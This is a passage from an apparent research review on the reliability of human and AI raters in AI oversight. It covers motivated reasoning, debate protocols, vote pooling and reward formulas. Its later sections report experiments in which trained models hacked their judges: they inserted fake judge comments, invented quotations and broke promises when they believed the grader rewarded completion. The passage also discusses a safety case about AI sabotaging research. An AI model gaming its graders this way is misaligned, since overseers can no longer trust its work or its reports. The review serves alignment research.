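An unbiased reader could behave in the same way. Consider again the rater with no stake in the minimum wage who is 90% sure that such laws don't reduce employment. Suppose she thinks that 70% of the sources she reads are reliable and always right, and that the rest are worthless and equally likely to reach either conclusion. If a source agrees with her, the chance that it is reliable is

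0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 81%.

If a source disagrees with her, the 0.9 becomes 0.1 and the chance falls to 32%. A hurried reader who didn't compare the argument with what she knew might give both sources 70%. With time to make the comparison, she would rate them 49 points apart, even if she had no wish for the law to succeed.

The extra time makes her a better judge if her 90% is well founded, but if it is mistaken, she will reject good arguments more firmly than she did in a hurry. She needs accurate information more than time. Bago and colleagues similarly suggest that, on climate change, accurate information may work better in the long run than making party loyalties less prominent.

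Bago, Rand and Pennycook found a less consistent pattern in *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, which compared how people rated conspiratorial and official explanations of the same kinds of events. The first experiment, with 1,028 people, used famous theories such as the faked moon landing, and being able to think freely made no difference. The second, with 1,000 people, used obscure theories, such as the claim that ecoterrorists blew up the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. In this experiment, people who could think freely told the two kinds of explanation apart better than people who had about 15 seconds.

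Only the quarter of participants most inclined to believe in conspiracies and the quarter least inclined to improved. The researchers suggest that people in the middle may not care much either way. If thinking simply brought people closer to their prior beliefs, the most conspiratorial quarter should have done worse. The researchers had not planned to compare the quarters, though, so the finding needs to be replicated.

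They also tested arguments that only raised doubts about the official account, for example by asking why Princess Diana's journey to hospital took so long. Thinking had no clear overall benefit with these arguments, even when the events were obscure. This may matter for debate, where a dishonest system can try to win by raising doubts about a correct answer without defending a detailed alternative. A judge can check a detailed story against what she knows, but she may have no explanation for an odd fact, however long she thinks about it.

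### Making the work easier

A company could make a hard task easier instead of giving people more time for it. If partisans fall back on their politics because the arithmetic is difficult, this should reduce slanted answers as well as mistakes. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, by Yu and Opfer (2024), tested this with 1,000 Americans and the familiar data on gun control or skin cream. Some participants first saw the usual table. Others saw two horizontal lines of equal length, one for each group, with coloured sections for the cities or patients that got better and worse. The lines let them compare the proportions by eye.

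People answered correctly 56% of the time with the lines and 43% with the table. (The 75% improvement in the paper's abstract refers to the odds of a correct answer.) The lines helped about equally for guns and skin cream, and about equally whether the data supported or contradicted people's views. So they reduced mistakes overall but didn't reduce bias.

Yu and Opfer also found that numerate people were especially likely to read the data on both skin cream and guns as confirming what they had expected. Few people have a political identity to defend over skin cream, so prior beliefs or overconfidence seem a likelier cause than partisan motive. But this finding came from an unplanned analysis, and Stagnaro and colleagues found no comparable effect of numeracy in their larger sample.

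Gustafsson and colleagues had more success against bias when they printed the percentages in the table. The two experiments also differed in topic and country, but a plausible explanation is that printed percentages leave the reader much less to work out. Readers given the lines still have to realise that they should compare the proportions, and 44% of answers were wrong even with this help. In the minimum-wage reply, the equivalent of printed percentages would be a sentence stating how much faster restaurants hired in the neighbouring states.

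### Fewer verdicts or worse ones

Time also has a price, and UK AISI leaves open whether the gain in quality is worth the lost verdicts. Suppose that for the same money a company can buy one slow verdict, which is right 80% of the time, or three fast ones, each right 65% of the time, and take the majority. If the fast raters' errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are right is

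3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ = 72%.

The slow verdict is better. The company would need seven fast verdicts to match it, and they would cost more than twice as much.

The fast raters' errors probably won't be independent, because the same fluent paragraph can mislead all of them. If they all react identically to half of the replies, their three votes on those replies amount to one. The three fast verdicts are then worth less than independent ones would be, and adding more helps less.

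| | Independent errors | Identical verdicts on half the replies | Identical verdicts on every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slow verdict | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three fast verdicts | 72% | 68% | 65% |
| Majority of seven fast verdicts | 80% | 73% | 65% |

Fast verdicts do better when extra time improves accuracy less. In the headline experiment with the six-second limit, hurried participants were right 69.6% of the time and slower ones 72.7%. If three hurried raters judged independently, their majority would be right 78% of the time, which beats a single slower verdict. They would lose this advantage only if they reacted identically to more than about 63% of the headlines. The comparison is biased toward speed, since the hurried participants did not work three times as fast. But it shows that a company can't choose between fast and slow verdicts without measuring how much its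 own raters improve with time.

A company could also give raters more time for some replies than for others. UK AISI notes that people should ideally decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, and asks whether they do so when judging AI output. Ten minutes are wasted on a reply with an obvious mistake, or on a proof that the rater couldn't follow in a week. They help most with something like the minimum-wage reply, where she can find the flaw if she looks. But she has to judge which kind of reply it is before she has read it properly.

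### Making people answer first

Some interfaces try to make people think when they would otherwise defer to the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call these designs cognitive forcing functions. In their experiment with 199 people, some participants had to make a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simply explaining the suggestions did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Such designs may therefore be least helpful for raters who want to finish quickly.

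Answering first can also reduce accuracy. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, people who gave a hurried answer and then had unlimited time to reconsider ended up less accurate on uncongenial and non-political headlines than people who answered only once. Their first answers seem to have influenced their final ones. A company that asks raters to commit to an answer before they see the AI's verdict should give them enough time to think it through.

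Having overseers answer before they see the model's answer doesn't reliably prevent deference. Recchia's freelancers gave their own probabilities before they read GPT-4's answers, and they still became more confident in its wrong answers after researching them. Answering first could even be harmful for a rater with a strong motive, because it gives her a position to defend, but none of these experiments tested that.

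### How little a judge needs to read

Debate can direct a judge's effort more precisely. Irving and colleagues had worked out which problems a debate could settle in principle, but not how much of the transcript a person must read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate the fewest bits (yes-or-no facts) a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict.

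Their main technique is cross-examination. One system, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation. If her result is wrong, at least one step must fail to follow from the values that went into it. Her opponent, Bob, gives the number of such a step, and the judge checks only that one. For a calculation with m steps, she has to inspect at most

log₂(m) + 3 bits.

To check one step of a calculation with m steps, the overseer reads log₂(m) bits to identify the step and three more to check its output against its two inputs. That comes to about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion, and all but three of them only identify the step.

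Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that she can't do much better. Each bit she reads can send her to one of two places next, so if she reads 20 bits, there are only about a million places she could look. If the right answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, she therefore needs to read about 20 bits. Choosing at random which bits to read would barely reduce that number.

The proof assumes that the judge makes the final check without error and that the debaters have unlimited ability to find mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would be as efficient. In the minimum-wage case, the final check might be whether the neighbouring states are a fair comparison, which isn't an arithmetic question.

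*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for arguments that depend on uncertain human judgements. It penalises one debater, Alice, for an argument that a few small errors could overturn. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that exactly 50 do, her opponent Bob can win by objecting that a single mistake would reverse the conclusion. If she says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by picking one of them at random. After 11 picks, his chance is about 96%.

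The debate must be run more times when each piece of evidence depends on further evidence. With three layers like this one, a single run has at least a one in 64 chance of ending at a false statement, which a person then judges. About 190 runs would give a 95% chance of catching Alice, whereas checking every statement would mean examining nearly a million.

That is a large saving, but it relies on the judge being consistent. If one failed check is enough to reject the whole argument, a judge who wrongly rejects 1% of true statements would reject an honest argument about 85% of the time over 190 runs. A judge who disliked the conclusion would have 190 chances to find a reason to reject the argument. Li and colleagues treat human judgement as a fixed source of correct answers, so their guarantees don't cover either case.

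## Do the errors cancel when judgements are pooled or used for training?

A company can ask several raters about the same reply and take a vote, and it trains its models on the verdicts of thousands of people. Either way, one rater's mistakes do little harm if the other raters make different ones. Raters who skim might well miss different flaws, but raters who want the same conclusion will tend to make the same mistakes.

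### What a majority can correct

*The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence* states the basic result, Condorcet's jury theorem, for a group choosing between two options. If each member picks the better option more than half the time, and all choose independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member. Its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Three independent raters who are each right 65% of the time reach 72% by majority vote, and eleven reach 85%.

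The theorem has a counterpart for numerical estimates. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, the usual statistical argument for averaging a crowd's estimates assumes that people's errors are uncorrelated and that people are right on average. Raters who share a bias violate the second assumption even if they never talk to each other.

Overseers A and B are each right 65% of the time, but A's errors favour neither side, while B readily accepts arguments for her own side and resists other arguments. The table shows how often panels of As and Bs would be right if all the Bs favoured the same side.

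| | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| As, all arguments | 65% | 72% | 85% |
| Bs, correct and congenial | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Bs, flawed and congenial | 35% | 28% | 15% |
| Bs, correct and uncongenial | 35% | 28% | 15% |
| Bs, flawed and uncongenial | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Bs, all arguments | 65% | 64% | 57% |

A single B accepts 65% of the flawed arguments for her side. A majority of three Bs accepts 72% of them, and a majority of eleven accepts 85%. Majority voting makes the verdict each member is more likely to give even more likely, whether it is right or wrong. A very large panel of Bs would accept every argument for their side, reject every argument against it, and be right half the time.

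The company could fix this without making anyone less partisan, by drawing each panel at random from a pool in which half the Bs lean each way. A randomly chosen member would then accept a flawed argument 35% of the time, whatever its slant, and a majority of eleven would be right 85% of the time, just like the As. For the minimum-wage reply, finding raters on both sides should be easy. Balancing a panel of employees who all want the product to ship is much harder, because the company may employ nobody who would welcome a delay.

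Pooling judgements doesn't cancel errors that come from a shared prior belief, just as it doesn't cancel those from a shared motive. If every rater has read the same trusted but mistaken sources about minimum wages, a vote will only make their error more consistent.

In real crowds, adding people seems to cancel errors only up to a point. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, groups of laypeople rated the accuracy of news stories, and their agreement with professional fact-checkers mostly stopped improving once a group had about 26 people. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the fact-checkers, who don't always agree with one another. But laypeople probably also share some mistakes that a larger group wouldn't remove.

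### Voting and discussion after a debate

Carro and colleagues had participants watch AI systems debate little-known scientific subjects, and also combined the participants' verdicts into group decisions. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's stated confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both improvements were statistically significant.

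These figures overstate the effect of voting because they compare groups before a debate with groups after one. After the debate, individual participants in the pooled sample were right about 61% of the time, so simple voting added about one percentage point and weighted voting about four. The percentages imply that there were only 72 groups, so even the four-point gain could easily be chance. A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 61% of the time, would be right 66% of the time, which is also compatible with the results.

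Participants' confidence did help predict their accuracy. Those who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. UK AISI asks whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to confident verdicts, or less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Carro's results are encouraging for subjects on which people have weak opinions. On political subjects, weighting by confidence could backfire. Gawronski attributes much of partisan bias to overconfidence, and if he is right, the most biased raters would get the most weight.

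Discussion among participants did not improve their accuracy. After the debate, some participants discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Other participants discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

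An earlier experiment on political facts had a more hopeful result. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) found in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* that people's beliefs became more accurate when they exchanged information, even in groups whose members all supported the same party. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because these people could revise their answers. For example, three people might estimate a figure at 110, 130 and 150 when the truth is 100, then learn that their average is 130. If the first is fairly confident and moves only to 112, while the second stays at 130 and the third moves to 140, the new average is about 127. The group has improved even though everyone started too high, but most of the shared error remains.

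This would work only if the people closest to the truth were the least willing to change their judgements. In George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker pointed out that participants were motivated to be accurate, and that a group more interested in stirring up controversy might behave differently. In Rathje's experiments, paying people for accuracy reduced partisan bias. The finding is therefore better evidence about a company's raters when they have a reason to be accurate than when they would rather defend a conclusion.

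### Panels of AI judges

AI judges cost much less than people, so a company might prefer to use them on its panels. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges personas that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas and 70.1% for human judges. These figures measure the accuracy of individual judges, so they don't show whether the judges' mistakes differed enough for a vote to remove them.

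Carro and colleagues found no such advantage. Their AI judges with assigned beliefs ended up about as accurate as people. Among AI judges without assigned beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. It seemed to lower the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Both models did well before the debate, probably because they already knew many of the facts, so they had less to learn from it than people did.

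The researchers then built panels of three or seven AI judges. They told some judges to hold a correct general belief about the subject and others to hold a mistaken one, and in half the panels the mistaken side had a majority of one. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a vote among three was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it. Accuracy stayed close to half because the vote mostly preserved whichever belief the majority had started with. Panels of seven were not reliably more accurate than panels of three.

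Discussion among the copies produced conformity. In panels of three, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree on an answer, 53.8% of minority judges gave way, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, lone judges with the correct belief gave up a right answer more often (25.8%) than lone judges with the mistaken belief adopted one (17.7%).

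Panels did better when Carro and colleagues mixed five models from three companies and gave them different demographic characters. Discussion raised the accuracy of judges on seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority judges now moved towards the right answer more often than away from it. The experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of mixing characters. The researchers also created the disagreements by telling models what to believe, and a model told to believe something may give way more or less easily than one that formed the belief itself.

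Different AI judges may still share a tendency to approve answers. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small AI models as judges and found that 60 to 65% of the best three judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues found that such errors made up at least 70% of judges' errors in 14 of the 20 experimental conditions they reviewed. These shares depend partly on how many of the answers were wrong. But if every judge on a panel tends to approve, the majority vote will be to approve more consistently than any single judge's vote.

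### What errors do to a reward

Training works like a very large vote spread over many answers. Any single judgement can be wrong, as long as better answers earn more reward on average.

To see when this holds, suppose a developer gives an answer a reward of 1 if the rater approves it and 0 if she doesn't. Let q be the chance that she would approve it if she made no slips. Now suppose she slips at random, reversing her verdict a fraction ε of the time. The answer's expected reward becomes

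R = q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)q

For two answers, the ε at the front cancels, and the difference in reward is

R₁ − R₂ = (1 − 2ε)(q₁ − q₂)

Random slips therefore shrink the difference between a good answer and a bad one, but they don't change which is ahead unless ε exceeds one half. At A's error rate of 35%, the difference is 30% of its original size. The number of verdicts needed to detect the difference grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)², so with a similar amount of noise, the developer needs about eleven times as many as it would without the slips.

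A leaning changes the formula by adding a bonus. Let b be how much more often the rater approves congenial answers than uncongenial ones of the same quality, and let g be ½ for a congenial answer and −½ for an uncongenial one. Then

R = ε + (1 − 2ε)q + bg

A flawed but congenial answer will earn more than a correct but uncongenial one if

b > (1 − 2ε)(q_correct − q_flawed)

Overseer B meets this condition. With ε = 0.35, b = 0.60, and q equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a flawed one, the right-hand side is 0.30. She approves 65% of flawed congenial arguments and 35% of correct uncongenial ones, so training on more of her verdicts would only make the model more reliably rank the flawed arguments above the correct ones.

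Real people in the headline experiments still accepted true uncongenial headlines more often than false congenial ones, though for some the difference was small. Among unpaid participants in Rathje's first experiment, it was small enough that a slightly stronger leaning would have reversed it.

The condition also shows that raters' leanings do more harm when raters are inattentive. If raters never slipped, a leaning would have to be worth a full point of reward to put a flawed answer ahead of a correct one. When they slip 45% of the time, a leaning worth just over 0.10 is enough. A company that can't remove its raters' leanings can still reduce the harm by getting the raters to read more carefully.

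When a model is trained on everyone's verdicts, its bias depends on b, the average bonus across raters. If half of them favour the minimum-wage law and half oppose it equally strongly, b is about zero and their leanings act like random noise. If the company happens to recruit mostly from one side, the leanings add a consistent bias towards that side.

### Inattentive errors are not random either

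The derivation is too generous in assuming that an inattentive rater errs at random. A rater who doesn't check the figures will probably go by what she notices without checking, such as how long, fluent or confident the reply is, and a model can learn to supply all of these. If she favours length, b in the formula would be a bonus for length, which the model can increase by writing more. If each extra paragraph added five percentage points to a flawed reply's chance of approval, seven would outweigh A's 30-point preference for correct answers.

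Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far such features sway people who judge debates. They had AI models debate which of two suspects was guilty in short detective stories with known solutions. In most versions, they rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit anchoring, people's tendency to stick with the first information they receive. The side with the rewritten speeches sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people then judged one debate.

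The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that received it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was individually statistically significant. The judges could earn a bonus for the right answer, and the researchers excluded people who failed questions about the story or read faster than 400 words a minute, so raters who skim might be easier to sway.

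Two features of the design probably enlarge the effect. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one AI judge and moved none in the opposite direction. The wordier speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, which a sensible judge might take into account. In a real debate, both sides could learn the same tricks, and their advantages might then partly cancel.

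### Judge hacking

Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting predictable errors in her reasoning. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. In a recursive debate, like the one about counting primes, the judge rules only on the last small claim, and a dishonest debater has some influence over which claim that is.

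A simple calculation shows why predictability matters. Say a judge is wrong about 2% of small claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any one of 50. If her errors are fresh slips that nobody can foresee, steering is useless and the debater still wins only 2% of the time. If she always gets the same claims wrong and the debater knows which, it needs only one of them among the 50. The chance of that is

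1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

Whether an error cancels out depends on whether a model could predict it. A lazy judge who always skips the arithmetic is easier to exploit than a partisan whose moods change from day to day.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose juries as a possible defence. If three judges each have blind spots covering 2% of claims, and those blind spots are independent, the majority is wrong about only 0.12% of claims. A debater's chance of finding at least one misjudged claim among 50 falls from 64% with one judge to about 6% with three. If the three judges have the same blind spots, it stays at 64%. Carro's panels of identical AI judges, in which the majority shared one assigned error, behaved much like judges with the same blind spots. But the debaters in that experiment argued for fixed statements and didn't search for the judges' weak points, so it didn't test juries against debaters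 who do.

Training can concentrate errors in raters' blind spots even if no model tries to exploit them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that optimising AI research for human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious mistakes, of which raters catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training removes exactly the mistakes they catch, 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones remain. The model now makes 26 mistakes instead of 100, but the same raters would catch only 35% of them, down from 74%. A company that measured the raters only before training would overestimate how reliable they are afterwards.

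### What happens when models train against a judge

Researchers have known about the basic problem for several years. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, cite Sharma and others, who attribute sycophancy to flawed rewards, and Wen and others, who showed that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually wrong answers. More recent experiments mostly use AI judges, because training needs far more verdicts than people could give.

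In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them when an AI judge accepted their answers as correct. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about four percentage points, but the judges accepted more answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance. With one small judge, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With one of the strongest judges, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy didn't change.

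In one accepted answer, the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A reader who followed the steps but assumed the last one was right would have approved it too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar failure when a model trains on its own verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether debate prevents this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge never saw the right answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

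In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments falsely presented as the judge's, and 60% of the way through training nearly all its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge had not changed, so the model had in effect learned to write solutions that made the judge lazy. The developers had also averaged eight separate verdicts from the judge on every solution, which reduces random variation but did not protect against errors the judge made every time.

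With debate, the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones stayed roughly steady for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak. The table compares the highest accuracy on new problems under each kind of reward.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Automatic comparison with the right answer | 77.3% |

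Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge's verdicts and perfect marking. The gain was only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy not collapsing afterwards. This matters because when nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Another experiment approximates training against an inattentive judge. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The model exploited this judge faster. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal slowed it more, almost restoring the accuracy of the ordinary judge with a critique. But the critic also learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution and using capital letters for emphasis, and the weakened judge often believed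 it when there was no rebuttal.

The critic could hack the ordinary judge as well. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer text. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers add restrictions like this. They also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, a format developers often use with human raters, and the model learned to exploit it faster than the baseline.

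These results support debate as a remedy for inattentive errors, including those that training encourages. They provide little evidence about motivated errors, because the judge had no stake in the answers to the mathematics problems. A critic can help a judge who favours long answers by pointing out a missing step, but this may be less effective with a judge who wants the answer to be true.

### Models that consider what the grader wants

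In these experiments, a model could find a judge's weaknesses by trial and error. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task.

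Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. With the late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the effect of beliefs about what the grader rewarded also tended to grow during training, although the strength of the trend varied between tests.

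The graders in these documents were automated, so the experiment didn't involve human bias. But a model that adjusts its behaviour to its beliefs about an automated grader could presumably do the same with people. If it learned that raters skim after the second paragraph, or that they support minimum-wage laws, it would not need thousands of trials to discover what they approve of. A leaning too small to show up in a company's tests could therefore affect training if the model had read about it.

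### How a safety argument treats human error

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate for safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developer trains the agent through debate to give correct answers, and keeps training it while it does its research.

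The argument requires that honest answers win the debates, which requires competent judges. Buhl and colleagues divide human errors much as the reward formula does. They expect random errors to "wash out over the course of training", so the developer only has to show that systematic error is small. Since people can't judge every debate, a model that imitates human judges would judge most debates. The developer also has to show that this model adds little systematic error of its own. If it imitates people faithfully, it will also reproduce their biases.

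The first half of this holds for errors that the agent can't predict. But not all inattention is random, because judges who skim favour wordy or confident arguments, and a debater can learn this pattern. Buhl and colleagues include claims that play on human biases or emotions among their examples of systematic error, and they expect cognitive biases and failures of reasoning to remain a problem.

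They limit the agent to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less biased on them. That should remove most partisan motives, but not the motives a company's own researchers are likely to have, such as wanting to confirm a favoured hypothesis or meet a launch date. Those would often bias everyone judging the debates in the same direction.

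Buhl and colleagues suggest showing that systematic error is small by running trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where developers can check the verdicts. They acknowledge that judges who do well in these trials may not do well on questions without checkable answers, and that nobody yet knows how small the error needs to be. They expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. Among other improvements, they propose giving judges better tools, choosing the right number and mix of judges, and letting debaters block types of claim on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. Blocking claims would help only with biases that developers already know about.
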